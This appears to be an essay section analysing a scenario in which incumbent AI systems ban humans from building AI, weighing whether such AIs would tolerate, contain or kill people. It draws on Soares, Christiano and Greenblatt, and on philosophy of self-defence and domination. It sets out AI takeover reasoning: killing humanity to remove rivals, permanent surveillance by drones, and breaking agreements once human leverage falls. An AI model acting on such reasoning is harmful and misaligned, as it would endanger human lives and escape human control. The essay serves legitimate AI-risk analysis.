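Newer research suggests that better surveillance makes repression easier. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. Officials bought more systems after unrest. Weather that normally brings people out to protest then had less effect in places that had bought more. The study supports two steps on the path from resistance to control, since resistance led to more monitoring, which reduced later resistance. It cannot show whether people protested less because they were more content or because they were more careful.

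Surveillance can also change whom a state represses and whom it tries to please. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found that Chinese counties with more digital surveillance arrested more political activists but spent less on public services. A government that can identify its opponents has less need to win everyone's support through public spending. Incumbents who watched people closely might likewise stop offering medicines or income in exchange for obedience. In Syria, Anita Gohdes's *Repression Technology* (2020) linked better internet access to more targeted killing by the government, and poor access to more indiscriminate killing. Better information may thus spare bystanders but make repression more effective against its targets.

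*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring parts of the former East Germany where the secret police had used different numbers of informers. Places with more informers had lower trust and less political participation long after the secret police were gone. People who trust each other less find it harder to organise a strike or a joint refusal, so monitoring could reduce human leverage even if no chips changed owners.

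Nearly all of this evidence comes from states that depend on human soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or change sides. Dissidents can sometimes win by persuading them to do so. Incumbents that relied on AI enforcement would face less of this risk, which is a reason to expect repression to work better for them than it has for governments.

### Comparing the cases

The chip controls can be set beside Iraq and encryption on the same four questions.

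| | Iraq, 1991–2003 | US encryption controls, 1991–2000 | US chip controls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Was there evasion?** | Yes, first over weapons, then mainly over sanctions | Yes, often openly and legally | Yes, by smuggling and renting |
| **Did monitoring deepen?** | Yes until 1998, then almost none on the ground until late 2002 | Officials tried, but the main proposals failed | Yes, unevenly |
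| **Did leverage fall?** | Military leverage fell, but oil won Iraq some diplomatic support | No, the software industry gained influence | No clear fall, since China could still trade concessions |
| **Did control reverse?** | Sanctions eroded, but formal control ended only after the invasion | Mostly | Access loosened several times, checks less often |

Of the three cases, only Iraq ended in war, and only Iraq clearly lost the ability to defend itself. The argument about leverage predicts this, but Iraq differs from the other two cases in too many ways for the comparison to show that leverage explains the outcome. The dispute was about weapons of mass destruction, it followed an earlier war, and one man ruled the country.

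This section includes Iraq because that dispute escalated and encryption because the controls were reversed, so the share of the three cases that ended badly doesn't show how often such disputes do. Undiscovered evasion and bans so effective that nobody tried to break them also leave few records. The United States led the enforcement in all three cases, and its courts, elections and exporters may lead it to loosen controls more often than an enforcer without them would.

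Someone who used North Korea as the example instead of Iraq might conclude that evasion is the safest course for a weak state, at least for one that can already do its enemies serious harm. North Korea evaded controls on nuclear technology for years, tested a bomb in 2006, and has not been invaded. Even before the test, it had leverage because its artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul.

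## How far AI systems would go: tolerate, contain or kill

People facing far stronger AI systems might have no deterrent comparable to North Korea's artillery. If some people kept trying to build new AI, the existing systems could tolerate the attempts, contain people closely enough that the attempts failed, or kill everyone.

Writers on AI risk have defended each of these predictions, mostly in blog posts and comments. Their numbers are guesses, since there is nothing yet to measure.

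### Kill: people who built one superintelligence could build another

Nate Soares of MIRI, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), asks what a superintelligence would do if it were completely indifferent to people. One part of his answer concerns rivals, and it has four premises:

1. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another.
2. The second could endanger the first, even if humans alone never could.
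3. Killing everyone is easier than making everything the AI owns secure against such a rival, and easier than monitoring people who are cleverly trying to defeat the monitoring.
4. The AI gives no weight to human lives.

If all four are true, the AI's best strategy would be to kill people before they build anything. Obeying a ban would not save them, because the AI would be killing them for what they could do.

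The first premise is weaker in the working case, because the incumbents have already taken most of the chips. One objection to the second is that a superintelligence can also build its own successors, probably faster than people could build a competitor. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, but Soares gives no figures for it and says only that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them.

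He also thinks that rivals are only one of several reasons, each sufficient, for an AI to kill humans. An indifferent AI could burn living things for energy, or enclose the Sun to collect its output and leave the Earth to freeze. Proving that monitoring takes few resources would therefore answer only his point about rivals.

### Tolerate: a rival too small to matter

The same difference in power can instead be an argument for tolerance. Suppose the incumbents have far more compute than people could ever gather on Earth. If compute largely determines how strong an AI is, the incumbents could defeat any AI that humans trained. They would not need to stop people from owning computers, or even watch closely what people did with them.

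Having far more compute may not guarantee that an AI would defeat a smaller one. An army of a billion soldiers could treat an army of a hundred as a minor nuisance, but an AI with a trillion times as much compute as another might not be able to do the same. The smaller AI might find a flaw in the larger one's software, or might only want to destroy something. Nobody has yet observed a fight between AIs of very different ability.

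Incumbent AI systems would tolerate human projects only if those projects were less trouble than killing everyone, however harmless they were in absolute terms. If the systems could kill everyone in a day and did not mind doing so, even a nuisance might be reason enough.

### Contain: several AI police for each person

Containment could mean small AI-controlled drones, several per person, that watch everyone all the time and physically stop any dangerous act. The incumbents would also build controls into every computer. People could otherwise live as they liked, perhaps in great wealth.

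A commenter on Soares's post argues that several superintelligent police per person would use little energy compared with human bodies, let alone compared with a trillionth of the AIs' resources. Rough arithmetic supports this for AIs that have spread beyond the Earth. Eight billion human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts. Even if the police used ten times as much, their 8 trillion watts would be about a fiftieth of a trillionth of the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. But 8 trillion watts is more than twice the electricity the world generates today. AIs that still relied on human power stations could not run such a force, and would have to choose whom to watch.

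Containment might also fail if it had to last long enough. A mathematical prodigy could work out in his head how to build an AI and find a hidden place to run it. To keep the total chance of failure below 1% over the roughly five billion years the Sun has left, the incumbents would have to hold the yearly chance to about two in a trillion. If they meant to contain people for as long as life could survive anywhere in the universe, perhaps 10³⁶ years, containment would eventually fail at almost any fixed yearly chance of failure.

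The chance could also fall over time. If the incumbents kept growing while people did not, an escaped AI would matter less each century. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first century and halves every century after that. The total risk over all future time is then at most 2 in 1,000, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Containment's chance of lasting therefore depends more on whether the gap in power keeps growing than on how much time passes. Containment would fail if the incumbents reached physical limits and a very small AI could still do them serious damage.

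### What sparing people would cost

In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that the argument for killing humans isn't quantified. He guesses that killing them would gain an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources. Most of the gain would come from speed, because industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and avoiding that might delay the AI by about a month. He also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humans much lower than one in a billion by devoting much less than a trillionth of its resources to security.

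These guesses make it possible to compare the three responses. Suppose the incumbents lose one billionth of everything they will ever own by leaving people alive, which is the top of Christiano's range, and would lose 1% if a human project succeeded. If they tolerate human projects and one in a million succeeds, the expected loss from those projects is 0.000001 × 0.01, or 10 billionths. Adding the billionth for leaving people alive brings the total to 11 billionths. If they instead contain people, which uses another trillionth and has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, the total is about 1.01 billionths.

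| Situation | Cost of tolerating | Cost of containing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incumbents, cheap monitoring | 11 | 1.01 |
| Strong incumbents, monitoring costs 100 | 11 | 101 |
| Human projects have a one-in-a-trillion chance | Just over 1 | 1.001 |
| Weaker incumbents | 100,001 | 2,001 |

(All figures are in billionths of the incumbents' future resources. In the last row, human projects have a 1% chance of doing the damage if tolerated and a 1 in 10,000 chance if contained, and monitoring costs 1,000. Apart from Christiano's guesses, the numbers are invented.)

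The incumbents would spare people if they valued human survival more than what they would give up by tolerating or containing them, whichever was less. In the first row, an AI that valued human survival at 5 billionths would contain people. If monitoring took a hundred thousand times more resources, as in the second row, the same AI would kill them, because keeping itself safe while they lived would require more than it was willing to give up.

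If containing people takes few resources, an AI does not need to kill them for safety, which was Soares's point about rivals. But an AI that placed no value at all on people would still kill them in every row of the table, to save the last billionth of its resources that keeping them alive would take.

The table assumes that AI systems could kill everyone with certainty and at no loss to themselves. This assumption is least realistic for the weaker incumbents, since a failed attempt would start the war they had reason to avoid. The figure of 2,001 for these incumbents should therefore be lower, though nobody can say by how much. Simon Goldstein's bargaining analysis, which covers only AIs of roughly human-level power, is a better guide to their case.

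### Weak AIs, and AIs at war with one another

Christiano expects AIs to kill people in some circumstances. He thinks the most likely is a conflict between powerful AI systems. If all the AIs waited a month to keep the Earth habitable, they would lose almost nothing as a group. But if factories doubled every month, an AI that waited while its rival did not would end up half its rival's size and might then lose everything.

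He also thinks weak AIs are dangerous. They might carry out threats to make people back down, or find that they could only be sure of being safe from people by killing them. Some AIs might have goals that clash with human life in particular, such as turning the Earth into one large data centre, or might be in a hurry. He thinks AIs are less likely to kill people out of pure indifference than for any of these reasons.

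Soares replies that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. The working case assumes that several incumbents are at peace, so Christiano's main reason does not apply while the peace lasts. Peace would not protect people from indifferent AIs, and *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* makes its gloomy prediction about a group of superintelligences that do not care about people.

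The danger from weak AIs is disputed too. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missiles, sabotage or a competing AI, so releasing a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answers that killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI could often do better by quietly building up power. He also points out that human coups kill surprisingly few people. But coup leaders usually want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, and an AI might not want either.

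If incumbents are more likely to kill when they are weak, they might be most dangerous early in a ban, when they could not yet watch everyone and a hidden laboratory could still hurt them. People would also have the most leverage then, so resistance would have its best chance of working when it was also most likely to get people killed.

### Whether an AI would care a little

Much of the disagreement is about whether AIs would be willing to spend even a billionth of their resources on human survival. Christiano argues that people spend far more than a trillionth of theirs (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on protecting the environment, honouring gods they do not believe in and treating fictional characters well. He finds it hard to imagine a mind we could confidently say would care less than that about the civilisation that created it.

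Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave Earth its sunlight just because it would give up very little by doing so. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to let that much through to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, a request he says Arnault would refuse.

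Both comparisons can be right. Arnault refuses most strangers but gives money to some causes, and humanity supports thousands of odd causes while ignoring countless others. Human survival depends on whether an AI would choose to support it. Soares thinks that making an AI care about human survival, in a form that people would recognise as survival, is almost as hard as giving AIs the right goals in general. He expects an AI that cared about something like humans to build an improved imitation of them.

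A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that valuing something a little doesn't mean giving it a small share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the grocery budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a living humanity to a dead one but still choose an extra galaxy over either, if a month's delay would lose it that galaxy. Greenblatt replies that he means a kind of caring that sets aside a tiny share of resources however large the total is. He adds that even people who try to maximise total welfare would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

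He first estimated a chance of about 85% that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, including AIs that expected another civilisation to reward them for it. In a later comment, he put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to use one part in ten billion of their resources for this at 35%. A reader of the copy on Redwood Research's website put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%, mostly because AIs might trade with aliens. If AIs had limited goals, as in Matthew Barnett's objection, even weak concern for people would probably be enough for AIs to keep them alive.

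### Estimates of how many people would die

Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Greenblatt, in a more detailed estimate, expected about half of all living people to die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Both estimates apply only if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act against their developers' intentions, have already taken over.

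Greenblatt attributes about 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk to industrial expansion, such as factories that boil the oceans. Another 4 points come from AIs that want to kill people. The rest comes from AIs killing people to win or keep power, which includes removing the threat that people might still pose. Removing that threat is the motive behind Soares's point about rivals, and it accounts for at most about a quarter of the extinction risk. It matters more for the number of deaths, because Greenblatt thinks that seizing and keeping power would kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial expansion had not already killed everyone. He later raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to about 35%.

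In a 2026 reply on *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that this underrates resistance. He expects people to fight desperately rather than wait quietly while the oceans boil, so that either they defeat the AI early or it exterminates them to end the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and leaves the survivors alone. He compares this to airliner crashes, where roughly half of all fatal accidents kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.

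Levin gives a 29% chance of human extinction or of a few survivors kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance of outcomes that kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of outcomes that kill fewer than 1%. If AIs take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. He does not show the calculation, but the figure fits if takeover happens only in the first two groups of outcomes and those in the second kill half of all people on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

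That calculation assigns almost no probability to AIs taking control without killing many people and then containing them. Adding 10 percentage points for such takeovers would lower the expected share of deaths to 33 / 47, or about 70%. Levin thinks nonlethal control would probably take an AI more effort than killing. His estimate therefore depends on much the same judgement about monitoring as Soares's third premise, and people under constant watch might never be able to mount the desperate resistance he describes.

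None of these figures is the chance of death under a ban, because incumbents that impose a ban have chosen to restrict people instead of seizing everything. The estimates are more useful for showing which assumptions change the result.

### What each response would mean for resistance

If the incumbent AI systems would tolerate human projects, resistance would not matter, because people could build what they liked and nothing they built would ever change who was in charge. If the systems would instead contain people, they would respond to resistance with permanent policing.

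Soares and Levin give different reasons why an AI would kill people, and their reasons support different responses. Soares argues that people are a threat as long as they can build a rival AI, so an indifferent AI would kill even those who obey. People who resisted would lose nothing they were not already going to lose, and resisting early enough might save them. Levin argues that fighting back is what forces the AI to choose extermination. A population that could credibly surrender might survive, but it would first have to overcome the difficulty Iraq had in proving that it had disarmed.

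A ban on human access to AI compute and research would itself be some evidence of how AI systems would respond to resistance. AI systems too strong to be hurt would not have bothered with a ban, and neither would completely indifferent ones that could safely kill everyone. Those that did impose one probably either need people or fear a war with them, or have some concern for them. The two kinds might look the same for years. As they grew stronger, AI systems held back only by weakness would lose their reason to spare people, while those that cared about people could treat them better at less risk to themselves.

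People would badly want to know which kind of AI they faced. Small acts of defiance would be a poor way to find out, because both kinds would respond with more monitoring. It would be more informative if the incumbents made a concession they didn't need to make, though an AI that still depended on human workers might do that too.

### When total control costs almost nothing

Policing people would take so little of an AI's resources that it would not need to kill them, and for the same reason it could watch everyone. Human enforcers have had to be selective, since inspectors and informers need salaries and false alarms take up people's time. An AI that could assign several police to each person could watch all eight billion people and check each suspicion immediately, instead of guessing who was building forbidden AI.

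Resistance would then do much less to limit control. A strike by the technicians who install sensors would not hinder incumbents whose machines could do the work instead, and evasion would not exhaust the incumbents' budget. If monitoring used a trillionth of their resources, ending it would free only that trillionth, so even a very small remaining risk would be reason to continue.

Such control might be less intrusive in daily life than clumsier control. Police that could stop a forbidden training run as it began would not need to restrict publications, close laboratories or punish people on suspicion alone. The incumbents could allow far more research than an enforcer that saw only chip sales and electricity bills. But the same machines could stop a strike, a protest or a private conversation with no extra effort, and people would have no way to prevent this.

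Soares agrees that it would be wrong to say humanity will die if he meant that it would be confined to the solar system and kept at a low level of technology forever, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely. Others disagree about how bad a comfortable version of it would be. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025) includes a scenario in which an AI takes control without bloodshed, lightly prevents people from building competing AI or settling space, and rapidly improves their welfare. One respondent still counted this as doom because so much of the future would be lost. But according to its summary of results, about 80% of the 21 people who answered a question on the definition of doom did not think doom included disempowerment.

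## Whether resistance justifies more control

Even if incumbents could police everyone with almost no resources, they would still need a right to do it. Defiance can explain a punishment without justifying it. A court may jail a driver who keeps driving after losing his licence, and a gang may burn down the shop of someone who refuses to pay protection money. Both are responding to defiance, but only the court can justify its response that way.

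An enforcer that wanted to justify stricter measures could argue from four premises:

1. Unrestricted building of AI gravely endangers others.
2. Milder measures have failed because people evade them.
3. Stricter measures would work.
4. The harm they do would be proportionate to the danger.

If all four are true, the enforcer concludes, it may impose the stricter measures.

### The argument at its strongest

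The claim about danger is most convincing when the danger is real and the builders are reckless. Suppose a laboratory is a week from finishing a model that its own engineers give a 10% chance of escaping and killing a million people. The directors have read the engineers' report but are going ahead because they want to be first. Most of those at risk are humans who never agreed to it. Under almost any moral view, it would be permissible to stop this laboratory by force if nothing gentler worked, and it hardly matters whether a person or an AI does so.

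But a threat to the incumbents' position doesn't by itself count as a danger to others. If a human-built AI would only take customers from them, they have no more right to use force than a company has against a competitor. Some AI projects could also be dangerous while most were harmless, like the hospital model that only predicts how molecules behave.

The claim that milder measures have failed would be strong if the laboratory had twice promised to stop, accepted supervised compute in return and secretly carried on. But evasion alone doesn't show failure. A limit has worked if nine projects in ten obey it and it keeps the tenth too small to be dangerous. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan (2016) argues in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* that an attacker loses only the right not to suffer force that the defender knows will prevent the wrong. On this view, a laboratory that hides chips is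 still protected against some of what the incumbents might want to do to it.

Needing stricter measures is in some tension with expecting them to work. Incumbents that could halt any forbidden training run in its first minute would struggle to justify also reading researchers' letters. Without that ability, they would have a better case for broad powers but less reason to expect success, since a harsher ban can also push harmless groups into evasion.

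Whether a stricter measure is proportionate depends on what it adds to existing measures. Suppose that unrestricted building would bring a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills 10 million people. The present ban lowers this to 0.1%, and a stricter one would lower it to 0.05%. The stricter ban would then save an additional 0.0005 × 10,000,000 = 5,000 lives a year on average. An enforcer that compared it with no ban would credit it with saving 95,000, which is 19 times the correct figure. Saving 5,000 lives a year could still justify a lot of inspection, but not if the stricter ban also held back medical research that would have saved 6,000 a year.

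Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how many wrongdoers a defender harms. Ferzan thinks a victim may kill any number of culpable attackers if she has to. Jeff McMahan thinks the number can matter even then, and tries to explain how in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War* (2011). If he is right, treatment that would be proportionate when applied to one hidden laboratory might be excessive when applied to ten thousand.

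All four premises could be true of a raid on the reckless laboratory but false of a rule that lets the incumbents search every researcher.

### When the enforcer provoked the resistance

In a 1999 case in Washington State, a judge imagined a white supremacist who shouts racial abuse at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader. The mourners rush at him, and he shoots several of them. Many people feel that the mourners were wrong to attack him, but that he still can't plead self-defence.

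Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, explains this by distinguishing provocateurs from aggressors. An aggressor's attack makes it permissible for the victim to use force against him, but a provocation does not make it permissible to attack the provocateur. The provocateur still loses the right to defend himself, because he started the fight knowing the risk and without justification or excuse. If the person he provoked attacks him, both have done wrong.

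Incumbents would be in a similar position if they imposed an unjustified ban knowing that it would drive people to sabotage. The sabotage might be wrong, but they would not be justified in using force to protect themselves against it. Setting the limit very low in order to have evaders to punish would be worse. Ferzan discusses the film *Death Wish*, in which a man poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can shoot them. She thinks he is not justified in shooting them, because he makes himself a vigilante and takes over a role that belongs to the state.

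Foreseeing trouble does not by itself make someone a provocateur. A woman who leaves home knowing that a bully is waiting outside keeps her right to defend herself, because she is entitled to go out. Likewise, if incumbents had a justified ban, they would keep their right to defend it even if they predicted that people would resist.

Even incumbents whose ban is unjustified have a good argument for stepping in when resistance to it endangers other people. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago lies to Othello, who then kills his wife, Desdemona. Ferzan thinks that Iago, having created the danger, would have a duty to save Desdemona if he could. Incumbents whose unfair ban had driven a laboratory to work secretly and recklessly might therefore have a duty to stop it from killing bystanders. They would still have to choose the least harmful way to stop it, which might be to lift the ban and let the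 laboratory work in the open.

Not everyone agrees that people who provoke an attack lose their right of self-defence. The law usually denies a defence to defendants who contrived the conditions for it. But *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017) reports that most criminal theorists would allow the defence and then hold the person liable for contriving those conditions. By their reasoning, the incumbents could be right to stop a saboteur and still be to blame for creating the confrontation.

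Ferzan thinks provocateurs lose the right to resist only as much force as they expected to provoke. Awkwardly, this also means that an incumbent that foresaw a bombing would lose the right to stop it by force, while a careless one that expected only a few broken windows would keep that right.

Provocation may also reduce the resisters' guilt. *Provocation as Partial Justification and Partial Excuse* (Berman, 2011) treats provocation as making a killing both less wrong and less blameworthy. Even if an unfair ban provoked people into doing something unjustified, the provocation would be a reason to punish them less.

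### Judging one's own cause

In his *Second Treatise*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke considers what would happen if people lived without a government and everyone could punish wrongdoers. He accepts that it would go badly, because people favour themselves and their friends and punish their enemies too harshly. His remedy is a government with settled laws and an impartial judge. He rejects absolute monarchy as a remedy because the monarch commands many people and still judges his own disputes.

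In the working case, the incumbents set the limit, decide who has broken it, choose the penalty and keep any compute they confiscate. They might be right about a particular laboratory, but nobody independent could check, and the incumbents would gain from many of their mistakes. Better reasoning would help them avoid honest errors, but they would still have an interest in the result.

The incumbents could reply by citing Locke themselves. He says that when two parties have no judge on earth to appeal to, each must decide for itself whether the other has started a war. But the laboratory could claim the same right. Both would then be acting on their own judgement, which is the situation Locke wanted government to end.

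Locke also argues that people may resist rulers who invade their rights, just as honest men may oppose robbers, and that the invader is to blame for any bloodshed that follows. He expects people to put up with bad laws and serious mistakes, and to rebel only after "a long train of Abuses, Prevarications and Artifices, all tending the same way". Ten rounds of tightening might look like such a pattern even if the incumbents had sincerely meant each round to be the last.

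Locke was writing about rulers to whom the people had entrusted power, and nobody has entrusted any to the incumbents. A different passage, in the *Second Treatise of Government*, may fit them better. It holds that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person. If the ban amounts to such an attempt, the incumbents are aggressors rather than provocateurs, and resisting them can be legitimate self-defence. This would not excuse the reckless laboratory, because bystanders have rights against it too.

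### People who evaded nothing

When the incumbents respond to a hidden cluster by searching everyone, they harm people who obeyed the ban along with those who broke it. To justify this, they would need to show either that the people who obeyed are also liable to this harm or that there is a reason to harm people who are not liable.

McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, defines a person as liable to be killed if they have acted in a way that means killing them would not wrong them. The idea extends to lesser harms. Unlike desert, liability alone gives no reason to harm someone when the harm would prevent nothing.

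McMahan thinks people can be liable to defensive force without being at fault. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads towards a pedestrian. The driver is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that driving posed a tiny risk to others. A hospital that trained a large model in good faith might be liable for the same reason if the model turned out to be dangerous. Ferzan bases this kind of liability on culpability, so on her view the hospital would not be liable. Neither view makes someone liable for owning an ordinary phone or living near a hidden laboratory.

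Harming people who are not liable wrongs them, but it may still be justified if it prevents something much worse. In another of McMahan's examples, a bomber pilot in a just war is about to destroy a military target, and the explosion will kill innocent civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The deaths are proportionate to what the raid would achieve, so the pilot is justified. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun, and McMahan finds it hard to believe that it would be wrong for them to use it to save themselves.

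If he is right, innocent people might be permitted to resist a search that the incumbents were justified in carrying out. Refusing to open the door would not show that the people inside had done anything wrong, and the incumbents could not treat it as a new offence that justified harsher measures.

The example is also a problem for McMahan's own theory. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff argues that if responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm makes people liable to attack, then soldiers who endanger innocent people in a just war are liable too. McMahan responds to this challenge in *Justification and Liability in War*. He has held elsewhere that people who act with justification are not liable, but that makes it harder to explain why the civilians may shoot.

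### How much the enforcer must know about a person

Incumbents might want to act against people who haven't built anything yet. McMahan approaches this problem with the example of a villain who points a gun at you and starts to squeeze the trigger. The gun is empty, but neither of you knows it. The villain poses no real threat, but McMahan doubts that you would wrong him by shooting, because he is trying to murder you.

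McMahan then asks how far this extends, and says he does not know where to draw a principled line. The villain might check his gun, find it empty and never pull the trigger. Someone else might intend to kill in the future, with or without making preparations, or only if certain conditions arise.

Researchers could fall anywhere along a similar scale. One knows how to train a large model, another would do it if the ban ended, and a third has bought the chips and written the code. Knowledge alone seems a poor basis for liability, because most people who could do something dangerous never do it. Preparation is much better evidence of what someone intends, though even the third researcher could change their mind.

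States already practise preventive detention, which means holding people for what they might do. Quarantine is the easiest kind to defend because an infected person can spread a disease without choosing to, and the quarantine ends when the infection does. A researcher can decide not to build anything, so detaining one on a prediction treats a free choice as if it were involuntary. The detention also has no natural end, because the researcher will still know how to train a model.

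Suppose 14% of the groups that evade the ban are hostile, as in the earlier example. If the incumbents detained one person from each of 100 such groups, about 86 of the detainees would come from harmless groups. Ferzan's 2016 chapter would make this very hard to defend, because it holds that attackers forfeit their rights only to defenders who know they must use force. The incumbents could answer that 14% is alarming if each hostile group could kill millions, and people do accept evacuations when the chance of disaster is lower than that.

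An evacuation lasts only a few days, though, and nobody treats the evacuees as suspects. The more a measure takes from someone, the stronger the evidence about that person should be. A 14% chance might justify inspecting a group's computers but not imprisoning its members. Philosophers disagree about whether statistics about a group could ever be enough to justify imprisoning someone. Some think a high enough probability would be, while others want evidence that this particular person did or planned something.

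### Living at another's mercy

Even if the incumbents made none of these mistakes and enforced the ban so gently that most people never noticed, the political philosopher Philip Pettit would still consider it wrong. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a Roman idea that being free means having no master. The standard example is a slave with a kind and gentle master. The slave can do mostly what he likes, but only because the master allows it, so he is not free. Pettit calls this domination. People under a ban might be rich and rarely face interference, but still depend on the incumbents' continuing goodwill.

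The enforcer's best answer is that a laboratory with its own superintelligence might dominate everyone else, so stopping it protects freedom. Pettit's theory allows this argument. *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* (Beaumont, 2019) discusses Pettit's disagreement with John Stuart Mill, who thought coercion could reduce people's freedom of choice even when it did not dominate them. Pettit denies this, so an enforcer that people could control might stop the laboratory without making anyone less free in his sense. The incumbents cannot use this defence while they are accountable to nobody.

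Critics object that Pettit's standard for domination is too demanding. Any large enough group of your neighbours could overpower you if they chose to, so perhaps everyone is always dominated. If the ability to interfere is enough, the incumbents would dominate people even without a ban, and the complaint of domination would apply more to their power in general than to a particular new rule. But domination plausibly comes in degrees, and a rule that took away people's last means of resisting would leave them more dependent on the incumbents' goodwill.

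### Two bans that differ only in fairness

A laboratory hides 2,000 chips and starts a training run above the limit. The incumbents discover it and propose to halt the run, fine the laboratory and inspect every large data centre for five years.

Suppose the limit was fair. It applied to AIs and humans alike, human governments had agreed to it after open debate, and an independent court heard appeals. Now suppose the incumbents had imposed it only on humans, to protect their own share of the world's compute, and heard the appeals themselves. The laboratory, its motives and the danger are the same in both cases.

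| | The original ban was fair | The original ban was unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **The run endangers bystanders** | Halt it, fine the laboratory, and inspect if the benefit is large enough | Halt it to protect the bystanders, but do not punish the laboratory for breaking the ban or extend the ban |
| **The run threatens only the incumbents' share** | Halt it and fine the laboratory under the agreed rules | Leave it alone |

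When bystanders are in danger, whether the incumbents may halt the run doesn't depend on whether the ban is fair, but fairness matters a great deal to everything else. Under the fair ban, the laboratory broke a rule it had good reason to obey, and an outside court could check the incumbents' judgement. Under the unfair one, the incumbents would be citing resistance they had wrongfully provoked, and judging it themselves.

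Some philosophers would disagree with the table. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would judge both bans the same way if their results were the same. The unfairness would matter only through its effects, such as making people more likely to resist inspections. Someone who follows the theorists Christopher describes might accept that the incumbents may defend themselves even under the unfair ban, and then hold them responsible for imposing it.

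A fair ban can also become unfair later. Suppose human governments accepted the limit for ten years because nobody yet knew how to build safe AI, and the incumbents then kept it for another thirty years after someone had found out how. A laboratory that broke the limit in the fortieth year would have a much better defence than one that broke it in the first.

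## What could stop the tightening

A ban that began fairly would stay fair only if something held the incumbents to its terms. Researchers have suggested ways to restrain a stronger party, but mostly for cases involving rival states or humans who still control AI, so their ideas need adapting to a ban that AIs impose on humans.

### Agreements made while humans still have leverage

An early agreement would be meant to keep humans from getting worse terms as they lose leverage. Humans and incumbents would settle the limit on training and the conditions for lifting it while humans could still do serious damage.

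The incumbents' reasons for keeping the agreement may weaken. Suppose they would gain 10 by breaking it, but humans could respond with damage worth 15, so they keep it. If the damage humans can do falls by 10% a year, it drops below 10 in the fourth year (15 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 9.8), and the incumbents then gain more than they lose by breaking the agreement. If humans first obtained a promise in that year, the incumbents would already have reason to break it. Both sides lose when an AI cannot commit to later terms, since Mohseni found that humans would never wastefully halt one that could.

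Humans would therefore do better to bargain for things that preserve their strength than for comfort alone. A guaranteed income would not slow the decline in their capacity to do damage. If the agreement instead left power stations and chip factories in human hands, and that capacity fell by only 2% a year, it would stay above 10 for about twenty years.

Someone also has to enforce the agreement. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein) explains why a court could not do this. If one side broke a contract not to fight and won, there would be no working court and perhaps nobody left to bring a case.

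Humans would have to enforce the ban themselves, and even strong states hesitate to punish violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped because it wants to protect negotiations. This is one side of an old argument about American policy, but the same motive is easy to imagine under a ban. People who depended on an agreement for most of what they had left would be tempted to overlook one small breach after another.

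They might not be able to choose when to bargain either. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that arms control often becomes possible when domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, makes a state's future behaviour uncertain. A similar opening might come when the incumbents replaced themselves with newer systems, but by then humans might have much less to bargain with.

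### Inspection that both sides can bear

Monitoring reduces human leverage because it reveals more than whether people are obeying. Narrower inspections could check obedience without reducing that leverage. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the same problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Iraqi officials feared that UN inspections would reveal too much.

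Inspectors checking how much computation an AI laboratory had used for training might also learn where its chips are, which power lines supply them, what unpublished methods it has and who its best researchers are. The incumbents could use this information to disable or overtake the laboratory.

Suppose the incumbents will accept an agreement only if inspections catch at least 80% of forbidden training runs, and humans will accept one only if it reduces their leverage by no more than 10%.

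| Type of inspection | Forbidden runs caught | Leverage lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and electricity readings | 60% | 5% |
| Site visits and access to code | 90% | 30% |
| Sealed meter that reports only whether a run passed the limit | 90% | 8% |

(The numbers are invented.) Without the meter, no inspection satisfies both sides, even if neither wants a confrontation. With it, they can agree.

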